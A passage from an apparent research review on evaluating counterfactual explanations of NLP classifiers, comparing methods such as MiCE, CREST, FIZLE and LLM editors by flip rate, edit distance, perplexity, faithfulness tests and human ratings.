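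The human editors changed only 81% and 85% of the predicted labels. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the classifier, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose an editor always changes the gold label, and the classifier is right about 89% of texts, with independent errors on originals and edits. The predicted label then changes when the classifier is right about both versions or wrong about both, which happens in 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%, of cases. The human editors were already at that level, so 80% to 85% is a fairer standard than 100% for an editor without access to the classifier. LLaMA-2 fell short of that standard by 10 to 15 points.

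ΔP added little information beyond the flip rate. The two differ by only 0.01 for every group except MiCE, because the classifier gave most texts a probability close to 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the classifier was overconfident, as neural networks often are. MiCE stops editing as soon as the label changes, so more of its texts ended up near the decision boundary. This lowered its ΔP, but one would expect the closest counterfactuals to lie near that boundary.

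CEval's fifth score, diversity, is the distance between two counterfactuals for the same text, which might each reveal something different about the classifier. Diversity had a correlation of 0.93 with edit distance, so it mostly measured how much of the text each method rewrote.

The second dataset, SNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. GBDA flipped 94% of these labels, MiCE 85%, crowd workers 75%, and CREST and LLaMA-2 39% each. Despite their equal flip rates, CREST had a ΔP of only 0.10, compared with 0.33 for LLaMA-2. Nguyen and colleagues interpret such a gap as a sign that the texts are close to the decision boundary. Flips to the wrong label could also cause it. With three labels, the predicted label has a probability of at least one third. If the desired labels started with probabilities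 near zero, flips to them in 39% of cases would raise their average probability by about 0.13, which is more than CREST achieved.

### GPT-4-Turbo against a gradient-based search

McAleese and Keane compared five methods for explaining BERT classifiers on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, labelled by whether the sentence contains the answer. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the counterfactuals for both versions of FIZLE. McAleese and Keane used a variant of CLOSS that does not adjust the words' numerical representations. They report the median perplexity because a few very odd texts can distort the mean.

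| Method | SST-2 flip rate | SST-2 similarity | SST-2 perplexity | QNLI flip rate | QNLI similarity | QNLI perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

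On film reviews, GPT-4-Turbo, given only an instruction, flipped labels almost as often as CLOSS and wrote more fluent text. On QNLI, it failed more often than it succeeded. McAleese and Keane suggest that, for such tasks, identifying the words that matter to the classifier sometimes requires its gradients. In a film review, the words that express an opinion are easy to spot, and the classifier probably relies on many of them. In QNLI, the classifier must decide whether a sentence answers a question, which depends on how the two relate, and it may use cues that readers would not guess.

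CLOSS reached its 99% flip rate on QNLI with very small edits, and some of them may, like edit A, have flipped only the predicted label. If many did, GPT-4-Turbo's low score would partly reflect its attempt to change the actual answer. The flip rate doesn't measure this, and McAleese and Keane report no gold labels for the edited texts.

Polyjuice scored low on QNLI partly because it often wrote only a question and left out the sentence, which McAleese and Keane then had to add back.

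### Newer language models, and the effect of trying again

Both comparisons used language models that are now old. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, gave the same simple FIZLE prompt to three open models from 2024 and 2025, again to explain BERT classifiers. They then gave each model feedback and let it retry up to five times, until the classifier gave the edited text the desired label. In the lower half of the table, the feedback combines the classifier's confidence, a list of words that SHAP rates as important, and the language model's written criticism of its attempt.

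| Flip rate | Film reviews | News topics | SNLI, first sentence edited | SNLI, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, one attempt | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, one attempt | 68.4% | 16.4% | 45.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B, one attempt | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| OLMo2-7B, with retries | 98.5% | 74.5% | 64.0% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, with retries | 97.0% | 97.5% | 51.2% | 60.7% |
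| LLaMA3.3-70B, with retries | 100% | 97.5% | 59.2% | 60.2% |

With a single attempt, the best of these models did about as well as GPT-4-Turbo did in 2024, succeeding around 90% of the time on film reviews and about half the time or less on tasks that depend on the relation between two sentences. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ. None of the three models is among the strongest of 2026, and a stronger one might do better.

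Larger language models are also better at writing counterfactuals that flip their own labels. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, the flip rate across ten models rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. With the basic prompt, Qwen2.5-72B flipped its own label for 94% of film reviews. These figures are not comparable with the BERT results because the same model wrote and labelled the texts.

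Retrying made far more difference than the choice of model, and most of the gain seems to come from the extra attempts themselves. Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested OLMo2-7B without any feedback, and it kept rewriting until the classifier's label changed. Its flip rate was 96.4% on film reviews and 74.2% on news topics, almost the same as with the combined feedback. The rates were 97.0% and 79.4% when they told it to focus on randomly chosen words, and 96.8% and 80.2% when they told it to focus on words that SHAP rated as important.

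A method can raise its flip rate substantially just by making more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of changing the label, at least one of six would succeed 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, of the time. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In CEval, MiCE could test hundreds of versions of each review against the classifier, while LLaMA-2 got no feedback from it. A high flip rate after many attempts is also weak evidence that the method found the words that matter, since choosing words at random worked about as well as choosing important ones.

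On news topics, the retries produced texts that were less similar to the originals. Wang, Wang and Feldhus measured semantic similarity with a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers. The score is close to 1 if the two lists point in nearly the same direction. For LLaMA3.3-70B, retries with combined feedback raised the flip rate to 97.5%, but average similarity fell to 0.46, from 0.71 with one attempt. Similarity did not drop like this on film reviews.

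### A flip does not identify its cause

A successful flip shows the reader how the classifier labels the original text and the edited text. If the edit changed one word, the reader also knows that this change was enough to alter the label of this sentence.

When an edit makes two or more changes, a label flip alone doesn't show which of them caused it. In edit C, only the change to "sequel" was needed, but finding this out requires testing the intermediate texts, edits A and B. In CEval, MiCE's edits to film reviews changed 38.5 tokens on average. With 38 independent replacements, there would be 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, combinations to check. The changes could also affect the label only in combination, in which case undoing them one at a time would not fully explain the flip.

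Even a one-word flip shows only part of how a classifier behaves. The toy classifier only adds up weights, so "sequel" lowers a review's score by three points in every sentence. In a neural network, a word's effect can depend on all the words around it, so the same replacement might do nothing in the next review. Flip rate, an average over many such local facts, shows how often a method finds a label change. Establishing what the classifier relies on in general requires stronger tests.

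### Whose edits the average distance includes

The average distance depends on which texts are included. Nguyen and colleagues include only edits that changed the label, and *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) does the same. Excluding failed edits is sensible because their length doesn't measure how close the nearest counterfactual is, but it favours methods that succeed only on easy texts.

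Suppose flipping the classifier's label takes a change of 2 words in one review and 20 in another. A method that flips only the first has an average edit distance of 2. A better method that makes the same edit to the first review and also flips the second has an average of 11, so it appears to make much larger edits.

This bias probably did not affect the main conclusion for CEval's film reviews, because the two methods with the lowest flip rates, CREST and LLaMA-2, still had the largest distances. It may have affected the SNLI results. CREST had the smallest average distance there, 3.5 tokens compared with 4.1 for crowd workers, but it flipped only 39% of the labels compared with their 75%. The pairs whose labels it flipped may have been the ones that needed little editing.

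Including the failures creates the opposite problem, since a method that returns every text unchanged gets a perfect score for edit size. Something close to this happens with very small models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, a LLaMA model with one billion parameters changed its own label for only 3.5% of film reviews when the prompt first asked it to list the important words. Its texts still scored 0.83 out of 1 for closeness to the originals. Qwen2.5-72B, with the basic prompt, changed 94% of its labels but scored lower on closeness, at 0.78.

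A fairer comparison uses only texts for which both methods succeeded, or fixes the size of the edits and compares the other scores. *CREST* shows that the second approach can change the ranking. On SNLI, MiCE had the best overall scores once the researchers switched off its search for small edits, but CREST did better when they compared edits of similar size. They also found that requiring the smallest possible edit lowers quality in other respects, so comparing the methods at only one edit size can make either look better.

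Distance also gives every word equal weight. Edits A and B each change one word, but A raises the score by 3 points and B by 1.5. Semantic similarity has a different weakness, because replacing "loved" with "hated" is an ideal small edit but reverses the sentence's meaning.

### Fluency without the classifier

Perplexity is calculated without the classifier being explained, so texts with the same perplexity can have very different flip rates. In Wang, Wang and Feldhus's results, LLaMA3.3-70B's one-attempt edits to the first sentence of the SNLI pairs had a perplexity of 41.5. They flipped 40.2% of BERT's labels and 75.9% of the labels from RoBERTa, a related classifier.

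Perplexity can still help to interpret a flip, since a fluent text makes it less likely that the classifier merely reacted to garbled wording. But a method can easily achieve low perplexity without producing good counterfactuals. In McAleese and Keane's experiment, Polyjuice had by far the lowest perplexity on SST-2, but also the lowest flip rate and the lowest similarity. They point out that a language model can lower perplexity by rewriting the text in more predictable words. Each such change would seem to improve an original that was unusual but correct.

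Raw perplexity scores are also not comparable across datasets. HotFlip's perplexity was 653 on SST-2 and 132 on QNLI, but SST-2 contains many short fragments of film reviews, which give GPT-2 little context for predicting the next word. Ross and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing a language model's average error on the edited text by its error on the original. They aim for a ratio of 1, which means the edited text is as predictable as the original. MiCE scored 0.98 on film reviews. A ratio well below 1 would show that the edit had made the text more predictable, which would count as an improvement under raw perplexity.

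Perplexity and graded text quality do not always agree. In CEval, CREST's film reviews had a lower perplexity than either set of human edits but received the lowest grades from GPT-3.5. LLaMA-2 scored better than the human editors on both measures, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a reason to look for bias in language models used as graders. Human ratings are needed to show whether readers would agree with either measure.

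### The model that judges the flip

A flip rate also depends on which model assigns the labels. When LLaMA3.3-70B edited the first sentence of SNLI examples, retrying with feedback about the classifier's confidence flipped BERT's label in 58.0% of cases, compared with 40.2% for a single attempt. With RoBERTa labeling the same texts, the single attempt had the higher flip rate, at 75.9% compared with 65.4%. The retries had continued until BERT's label changed, and an edit that changes BERT's label may not change RoBERTa's.

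The choice of classifier for counting label flips may also explain conflicting results on film reviews. *CREST* reports far more flips for its own method than for competing methods, including MiCE, but in CEval MiCE was well ahead. CEval counted flips with the same BERT model that MiCE had used during its search, whereas CREST had checked its texts with a different model.

When a counterfactual is meant to explain a classifier, label flips should be measured with that classifier, even if it is inaccurate. Another model can at best estimate whether the gold label changed. In the toy example, the flip rates for predicted and gold labels are both 67%, although only edit C changes both labels.

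In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied how well models estimate changes in the gold label. They were mainly interested in counterfactuals as extra training data, where wrong labels do damage, and they say that explanation is a different purpose. Five language models wrote the edits, 15 models judged them, and 90 people labelled a sample. For 45 news articles edited by Qwen2.5-7B, BERT found a changed label in 31% of cases, the language model Phi4-14B in 67%, and people in 80%. For film reviews edited by the same model, people found a changed label in 62% of cases, while every judge model found one in at least 84%.

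One edit shows why judges disagree about a text's label. Llama3-70B tried to turn a baseball report into business news by inserting phrases such as "in Stock Market" and changing the text so that the pitcher Randy Johnson struck out "deals" instead of batters. A language model acting as judge expressed uncertainty before choosing "business", but someone who recognises Johnson's name might still call it sports.

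The judge models that most often came closest to people were unrelated to the model that wrote the edits and had no special training on the dataset. The best of them still differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average. The human labels may explain part of that gap. Participants judged that every SNLI edit changed the label, whichever model wrote it, although their agreement with each other across the study was only moderate.

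## Tests of whether the edit shows what the classifier relies on

A label flip alone does not show what caused it, so researchers need stronger evidence that a counterfactual is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should test faithfulness without considering whether people find an explanation convincing. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will be confident but wrong about why the program made that prediction.

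Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude people's ratings from tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also exclude gold labels, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones.

They do not count even an improvement in users' performance as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions, although the highlights would not show how the model works.

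They also argue for assessing how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and a single counterexample proves little.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume two models reason alike if they always make the same predictions. This assumption is debatable because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, but it suits counterfactuals, since the closest text with a different label depends only on the labels the classifier gives. In the tests below, what a classifier "relies on" means how its output depends on the text, regardless of its internal mechanism.

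### Putting the changed words back

Ross and colleagues describe a strict definition of a minimal edit, under which no part of the edit would produce the desired label without the rest. MiCE's edits may not meet this definition, but undoing each change in turn and rerunning the classifier would reveal some of the unnecessary changes.

Edit C turned "a dull sequel" into "a gripping film". Restoring "dull" keeps the label positive, but restoring "sequel" makes it negative again. The test therefore reduces edit C to edit A, "a dull film", with two extra runs of the classifier.

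If a classifier only adds up weights, we can reach a strictly minimal edit by undoing changes one at a time until no more can be undone without losing the new label. In a neural network, changes can interact, so this method can miss a smaller edit. For example, a classifier that handles negation correctly labels "It is true that I was bored" negative and "It is not true that I was not thrilled" positive. Undoing any one of the three changes makes the sentence negative again, so the method keeps all three. But undoing both insertions of "not" together gives "It is true that I was thrilled", which is positive with only one change.

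A strictly minimal edit can also miss the main cause. The toy classifier gives "a gripping, gripping, gripping sequel" a score of +0.5. Undoing any of the changes brings the score down to zero or below, so the edit passes the test. But the edit keeps the word with by far the largest weight, "sequel", and a reader would learn only that enough praise can outweigh it.

Some changes also have to be made together to keep the sentence grammatical. If an edit replaces a singular noun with a plural one and adjusts the verb, restoring only the original verb makes the sentence ungrammatical, and the classifier may react to that error. Removing every unnecessary change can therefore make the text worse, which is consistent with the trade-off between edit size and quality in *CREST*.

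### Feeding an edit back to its editor

Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, looked for unnecessary changes in a different way. They gave each method its own counterfactual and asked it to change the label again. If the method had turned text x into x′, then x itself is a known way back. A second edit, x″, that changes more words than the first must be longer than necessary. They call the excess inconsistency:

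inconsistency = max(0, d(x″, x′) − d(x′, x))

Here d is the edit distance. MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler were tested on 500 film reviews and about 7,000 newsgroup posts. TextFooler is an attack method that replaces influential words with synonyms.

| Average excess in the second edit (tokens) | MiCE | Polyjuice | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.86 | 6.21 | 0.01 |
| Newsgroup posts | 11.11 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

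MiCE's low figure for film reviews is misleading. When Filandrianos and colleagues had it edit its own output once more, the average over the two comparisons rose to 5.95. This implies that the third edit alone changed, on average, about 11 more tokens than necessary, since MiCE could have changed the label by returning to its previous text. The researchers suggest that remnants of the original review bias the classifier towards its first label, which makes it easier to return to that label than to leave it.

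The figure for newsgroup posts is harder to interpret because there are 20 possible labels and MiCE has to edit toward a particular one. If the second edit targeted a label other than the original, restoring the original text would not have produced the target label, so the excess does not prove that the edit was too long.

Filandrianos and colleagues point out that a low score proves little. TextFooler was the most consistent method, but it changed the label of only 62% of the film reviews. Polyjuice often deleted most of a review, cutting the average length from 204 tokens to 29. After such a large first edit, the second could hardly be larger, so the test fails to detect the unnecessary changes in the first. The test can prove that a method makes unnecessary changes, but unlike putting words back, it doesn't show which changes were unnecessary.

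### Planting a shortcut

In both of these tests, the researcher doesn't know in advance what the classifier relies on. To know this, the researcher can train a classifier to use a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to it. For example, the researcher might add a meaningless word to most of the negative reviews in the training data. The researcher then compares the classifier's predictions on pairs of texts that differ only in that word to check whether it has learned to use the word, and counts how often each method's counterfactuals change it.

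The count should be compared with chance. MiCE changes about 17% of the words in a film review, so an editor that picked the same number of words at random would change the planted word about 17% of the time. A method would have to change it much more often than that to show that it had detected the shortcut.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. They took tweets labelled by stance on subjects such as abortion and climate change, and had GPT-4 rewrite 70% of them to suggest a particular kind of writer, such as a teenager, a woman or a farmer. They assigned these traits unevenly so that the traits correlated with the stance labels.

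A classifier trained on the original labels learned the planted correlation, but one trained on new labels from GPT-4 largely did not. GPT-4 had labelled 64.8% of the tweets neutral, compared with 25.5% in the original data, which weakened the correlation. Researchers therefore have to check that a classifier uses the planted correlation before counting an explanation as wrong for not revealing it.

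ChatGPT then rewrote the test tweets to change one trait at a time. Gat and colleagues compared the shift in the classifier's probabilities with the shift produced by GPT-4's reference rewrites. For the classifier that had learned the correlation, ChatGPT's average error was 0.36, against 0.85 for tweets picked at random. The error in direction was 0.65 for ChatGPT and 0.77 for random tweets, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. ChatGPT's rewrites were much better than random tweets at showing how large the effect was, but only slightly better at showing which stance the change made more likely. Where a trait had little effect, the direction may have been mostly noise.

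This experiment measures how well counterfactuals estimate the effect of a trait that the researchers had already named, but not whether a method would reveal the trait if they hadn't named it. MiCE did reveal an unplanted shortcut, the film-review classifier's use of ratings such as "7/10". But there is no complete list of that classifier's shortcuts, so nobody knows how many MiCE missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut, though a single conspicuous word may be easier to find than the shortcuts that classifiers learn from ordinary data.

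### Comparing estimated effects with measured ones

A researcher can also measure what an ordinary classifier responds to by changing one aspect of a text and holding the rest constant. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built the *CEBaB* dataset for this from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowd workers edited each review to change what it said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. For instance, they changed "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". With the edits, the dataset contains 15,089 texts. Five people checked each one, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

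Running a classifier on both versions shows how much the changed aspect affects the classifier's output. Abraham and colleagues did this with a version of BERT that predicts one to five stars, and also collected star ratings from people. The table gives the average change when an aspect went from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in BERT's rating | Change in people's rating |
|---|---|---|
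| Food | +1.90 | +1.84 |
| Service | +1.42 | +0.98 |
| Ambiance | +1.27 | +0.93 |
| Noise | +0.75 | +0.72 |

Abraham and colleagues say that the two sets of effects agree well, and both are in the same order. But BERT gave service about 45% more weight than people did. A person judging an explanation of BERT might easily reject one that correctly gave service this much weight.

The measured effects then serve as a standard for explanation methods:

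error = average of Dist(P(x′) − P(x), estimated change)

P(x) is the list of probabilities the classifier gives to the five ratings, x′ is the human-edited review, and Dist is a measure of distance. People write and check the texts but never judge the explanation, and the formula does not use their star ratings. The test therefore follows Jacovi and Goldberg's rules.

Most of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested estimate a concept's effect without writing any text. Few did better than a simple baseline that replaces the counterfactual with another real review that has the same aspect labels as the edited one. Gat and colleagues later tested generated counterfactuals on the same data. They averaged the errors over five classifiers (three small networks and two Llama-2 models) and three distance measures.

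| Text used in place of the human edit | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Written by ChatGPT, with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Written by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Real review chosen by a specially trained matching model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Real review with the same aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value for the changed aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |

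Generated counterfactuals roughly halved the error of the simple baseline. T5, a small model by 2023 standards, did slightly better than ChatGPT, but it was trained on CEBaB's own human edits, the same kind of text that served as the standard. Averaging over ten texts helped every method, probably because the quirks of individual texts partly cancel out.

None of these methods used the explained classifier to write or choose the text. This is evidence against the view of Madsen and colleagues that texts written without a model cannot explain it. A good editor can write texts to test how much a known concept matters, and the classifier only has to label them. The classifier's guidance matters more for finding concepts that nobody had thought to test. CEBaB covers four aspects chosen in advance, so it cannot be used to discover that a classifier also responds to, for example, the length of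 a review.

In the CEBaB test, an edit that changes the service from bad to good need not change the predicted rating, and the score does not penalise edits that are longer than necessary. A method could therefore estimate all four effects accurately and still be poor at finding the smallest edit that flips a label.

### Getting the order of the effects right

Gat and colleagues also proposed a less demanding standard, which they call order-faithfulness. Suppose an explanation method gives each possible change C a score S(C), and E(C) is the true average effect of that change on the classifier. The method is order-faithful if, for any two changes,

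average S(C₁) > average S(C₂) exactly when E(C₁) > E(C₂)

A method can rank the effects of edits correctly even if its scores are inaccurate. For BERT, improving the food adds 1.90 stars and improving the service adds 1.42. Scores of 10 and 1 would put these effects in the right order, while scores of 1.60 and 1.65 would reverse them, although both are much closer to the true values. Gat and colleagues regard the correct order as a minimum requirement. Someone checking a hiring program needs to know whether gender affects its decisions more than experience does, even if the exact amounts are uncertain.

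They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, whereas methods that use only observed data can fail to be because of confounding. For example, if restaurants with bad food usually also have bad service, reviews that praise the food will get higher predicted ratings than reviews that criticise it, even from a classifier that responds only to service. Editing what a review says about the food while leaving the service unchanged removes this confounding.

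The theorem depends on approximate counterfactuals having the same average effect on the classifier as perfect ones. A language model that made its remarks about service more extreme than its remarks about food could reverse the order. Whether a particular language model avoids such errors has to be tested, and the error values in the table above measure accuracy, not how often the order was right.

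*LIBERTy* (2026) extends the comparison with measured effects and criticizes CEBaB for containing only short, simple restaurant reviews. Its own texts come from an explicit causal model, which specifies how concepts influence one another and the text. The researchers change one concept, let the change affect the concepts that depend on it, and have a language model write the resulting text. This makes the reference counterfactuals easy to produce and ties them exactly to the causal model, but the texts are synthetic rather than written by people.

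*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the idea to language models' written explanations by comparing each concept's effect with how often the explanations mention it. Researchers could test counterfactuals similarly, by checking whether edits most often change the concepts with the largest effects.

### Flips in isolated pockets

An edit can flip the label by reaching a region where the classifier behaves unusually. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) studied this in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, using tables of numbers rather than text. A classifier may give a label to a small region of inputs far from any training example with that label. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the predicted label stays the same along the whole path.

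To look for pockets, they drew random points around an input, no farther away than the nearest correctly classified example of another class. They then linked neighbouring points with the same label into chains and checked which chains reached a training example. Depending on the dataset and classifier, 29% to 81% of inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby.

A search may not end in a pocket even when one is present. On the data with the highest risk, records used to predict reoffending, unjustified points made up 27% of the nearby counterfactuals on average. Laugel and colleagues ran three search methods on the inputs most at risk. The lowest share of justified results was 63%, on a dataset of iris flowers, while the share on the reoffending data was at least 94%.

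Justification is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness to the classifier, because a pocket is a real feature of the classifier and a counterfactual inside it correctly shows the label assigned there. Laugel and colleagues want explanations to be faithful to the training data as well, so their definition requires a correctly classified example. Checking this requires gold labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude.

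Their definition does not apply directly to text, because there is no continuous path between words. A chain of one-word changes could replace the path. Edit A would then be justified if the training data included "a gripping film", correctly labelled positive, since the two texts differ by one word and both get a positive label. But edit A is misclassified, so requiring justification would not protect readers from a classifier's ordinary mistakes.

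### Consistency with what the classifier has learned

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, replaced the training data with what the classifier had learned about each class. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The classifier classified all three results as 7s with high confidence, but one was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, one looked like random noise and one looked fairly like a 7. The change of label alone was therefore not enough to tell which result was the most faithful.

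Their measure begins with random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the classifier's score for the desired class, adding a little randomness at each step. The results, s₁ to sₙ, are samples of what the classifier treats as typical of that class. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from them:

unfaithfulness(x′) = (1/n) Σ dist(x′, sⱼ)

The measure of implausibility is the same, except that it uses real examples of the class instead of the samples. The table shows both measures for data on Californian house prices. ECCCo is Altmeyer and colleagues' own method, REVISE uses a separate network that has learned what realistic data look like, and the last method only searches for a close counterfactual. One set of classifiers was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was also trained to generate realistic data.

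| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary classifiers | Implausibility, ordinary classifiers | Unfaithfulness, generative classifiers | Implausibility, generative classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Close counterfactual | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For ordinary classifiers, REVISE produced realistic counterfactuals that did not match what the classifiers had learned. ECCCo's counterfactuals were more faithful but much less realistic. The two methods nearly agreed when the classifiers had also learned what the data look like. ECCCo is more faithful by this measure partly because it searches for inputs with a high score for the desired class, and the samples used to judge faithfulness also have high scores.

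The toy classifier can be used to check directly whether typicality shows what a classifier relies on. If each three-word sequence of "a", "dull", "sequel", "gripping" and "film" has a probability proportional to e raised to its score, "gripping" fills about 41% of the positions and "sequel" about 1%. A sequence drawn from this distribution differs from edit A in 2.42 words on average, and from edit C in 2.10. Edit C is therefore more faithful by this measure, although putting "dull" back shows that half of that edit was unnecessary.

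The two tests disagree because they measure different things. Putting words back shows which edits changed the label of one text, so it favours edits that barely cross the boundary between labels. Altmeyer and colleagues measure whether the edited text is typical of the new label, so edits that go well past the boundary score better. They report that counterfactuals close to the original tended to score worse on both faithfulness and plausibility.

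All the results come from tabular and image data. The measure requires a suitable distance function and access to the classifier's gradients, and the gradual adjustment of noise has no direct equivalent for words.

### Changing the classifier instead of the explanation

If counterfactuals are unrealistic because the classifier has learned an unrealistic picture of each class, better training might help. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals during training. The training raises the classifier's score for real examples of a class and lowers it for counterfactuals aimed at that class, until the counterfactuals are hard to tell from the real examples. They also train the classifier on counterfactuals from early in the search, which barely differ from the original example and keep its label, so that it learns to resist small misleading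 changes.

They tested this on four synthetic datasets, four real tables and images of handwritten digits, again without text. Counterfactuals moved closer to real examples on seven of the nine datasets. The average distance fell by 59% in the best case, a synthetic dataset of concentric circles, but only by about 10% on three of the real tables and 6% on the digits. It did not fall significantly on the fourth table, which contains census data, or on a synthetic dataset with overlapping classes. The classifiers also became harder to fool with adversarial examples.

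The method produces a different classifier, so it cannot explain one already in use. It does suggest that counterfactuals can be unrealistic because of how the classifier works, in which case making them look realistic would hide the problem.

### Whether a faithful explanation needs natural text

Natural text is easier to read, and faithfulness arguably requires it too. Classifiers learn from ordinary writing and can behave erratically on other text, so an edit that changes the predicted label is better evidence of how a classifier handles its usual inputs if the edited text is fluent than if it is broken.

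The argument is sound, but its supporting evidence comes from tables and images. Laugel and colleagues and Altmeyer and colleagues provide evidence there for its premise, that a label can flip on inputs unlike the training data. Researchers can also test the premise directly on text. If "sequel" matters to a classifier, replacing it with "film", "story" or "comedy" should change the label in each case. If only a garbled replacement changes the label, the garbling is more likely the cause.

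For this argument, natural text is text that resembles what the classifier learned from, which is not always the most fluent English. Filandrianos and colleagues measured the perplexity of MiCE's film reviews with an ordinary GPT-2 and with one trained further on film reviews. After nine rounds of editing, perplexity had risen slightly under the ordinary model, from 4.25 to 4.45, but had fallen from 16.5 to 14.6 under the specialised one. This suggests that the reviews had become more typical of film reviews, though slightly less typical of general English. The specialised model is therefore better for judging whether a flip is representative.

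Wording can also be natural when readers reject the label. "A dull film" is good English, but readers and the toy classifier disagree about its label. The argument is therefore a reason to reject "a dull", but not to prefer "a gripping film" to "a dull film".

Strange text can even be the right choice for some purposes. The owner of a spam filter, for example, needs to know how it handles garbled messages, because some senders misspell words deliberately. Using a separate model to score naturalness can also steer the search away from the classifier's real peculiarities, as happened with REVISE on house prices. It is safer to use fluency to choose between edits that pass the other tests, and to report separately any flips that occur only in unnatural text.

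## Ratings by people, and how well automated scores match them

Researchers use perplexity, edit distance and grades from a language model as substitutes for readers' opinions, which they seldom collect directly. Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of counterfactual methods in 2021 and found that 21% included any evaluation with users and only 7% used people to compare one method with another, according to *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* by Domnich, Välja and colleagues.

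### How a rating study works

Researchers usually recruit raters through an online platform such as Prolific, which pays members of the public to complete surveys. Each rater scores one or more edited versions of a text, often from 1 to 5. Raters rarely agree exactly, so several people rate each text and the researchers average their scores. Careful researchers also shuffle the versions so no method benefits from always coming first, and add a trick question to catch people who click without reading.

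People are most often asked to rate fluency, meaning how well the text reads as English, and plausibility, which can mean several things. Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem complain in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (2025) that researchers often define these qualities loosely or not at all. To measure fluency, many researchers use some version of a question from 1990s machine-translation research, whether a text "reads like good English". For plausibility, Yang and colleagues (2020) told raters to consider mainly grammar and comprehension, while Gilo and Markovitch (2024) asked whether an edited film review was still a film review.

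A loose definition spoils the data because people use the same scale to answer different questions. Suppose three people rate the plausibility of edit A, "a dull film", which the toy classifier labels positive. The first checks the grammar and gives it 5. The second considers whether a reviewer might write it and gives it 4. The third considers whether it is believable as a positive review and gives it 1. The average, 3.3, describes none of these judgments, and recruiting more raters would make it more precise without solving this problem. A second study that happened to recruit more people like the first rater would report a higher score for the same text.

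Dobiczek and colleagues gave their raters written definitions of fluency and plausibility. A fluent text is grammatical, correctly spelled and capitalised, uses terms and names in the usual way and seems acceptable to the reader. Unfinished sentences count against it. A plausible counterfactual resembles real texts of its kind, expresses the sentiment of the new label and contains only changes that suit the subject. Most readers could apply the definition of fluency consistently, but the definition of plausibility combines three conditions, and a text can meet one and fail another.

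### Central bank statements rated by the public and by experts

The study used sentences from speeches, minutes and press conferences of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The classifier being explained labels each sentence hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. It is right about 71% of the time, according to Dobiczek's 2024 master's thesis, which has the same title as the paper and describes the experiment in more detail.

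Dobiczek and colleagues picked a new label at random for each sentence and had three methods write counterfactuals:

- Polyjuice, which writes without consulting the classifier.
- PPLM, which steers GPT-2 towards the new label by adjusting its internal states while it writes.
- RELITC, which blanks out the words with the highest importance scores and fills the gaps one at a time to suit the new label.

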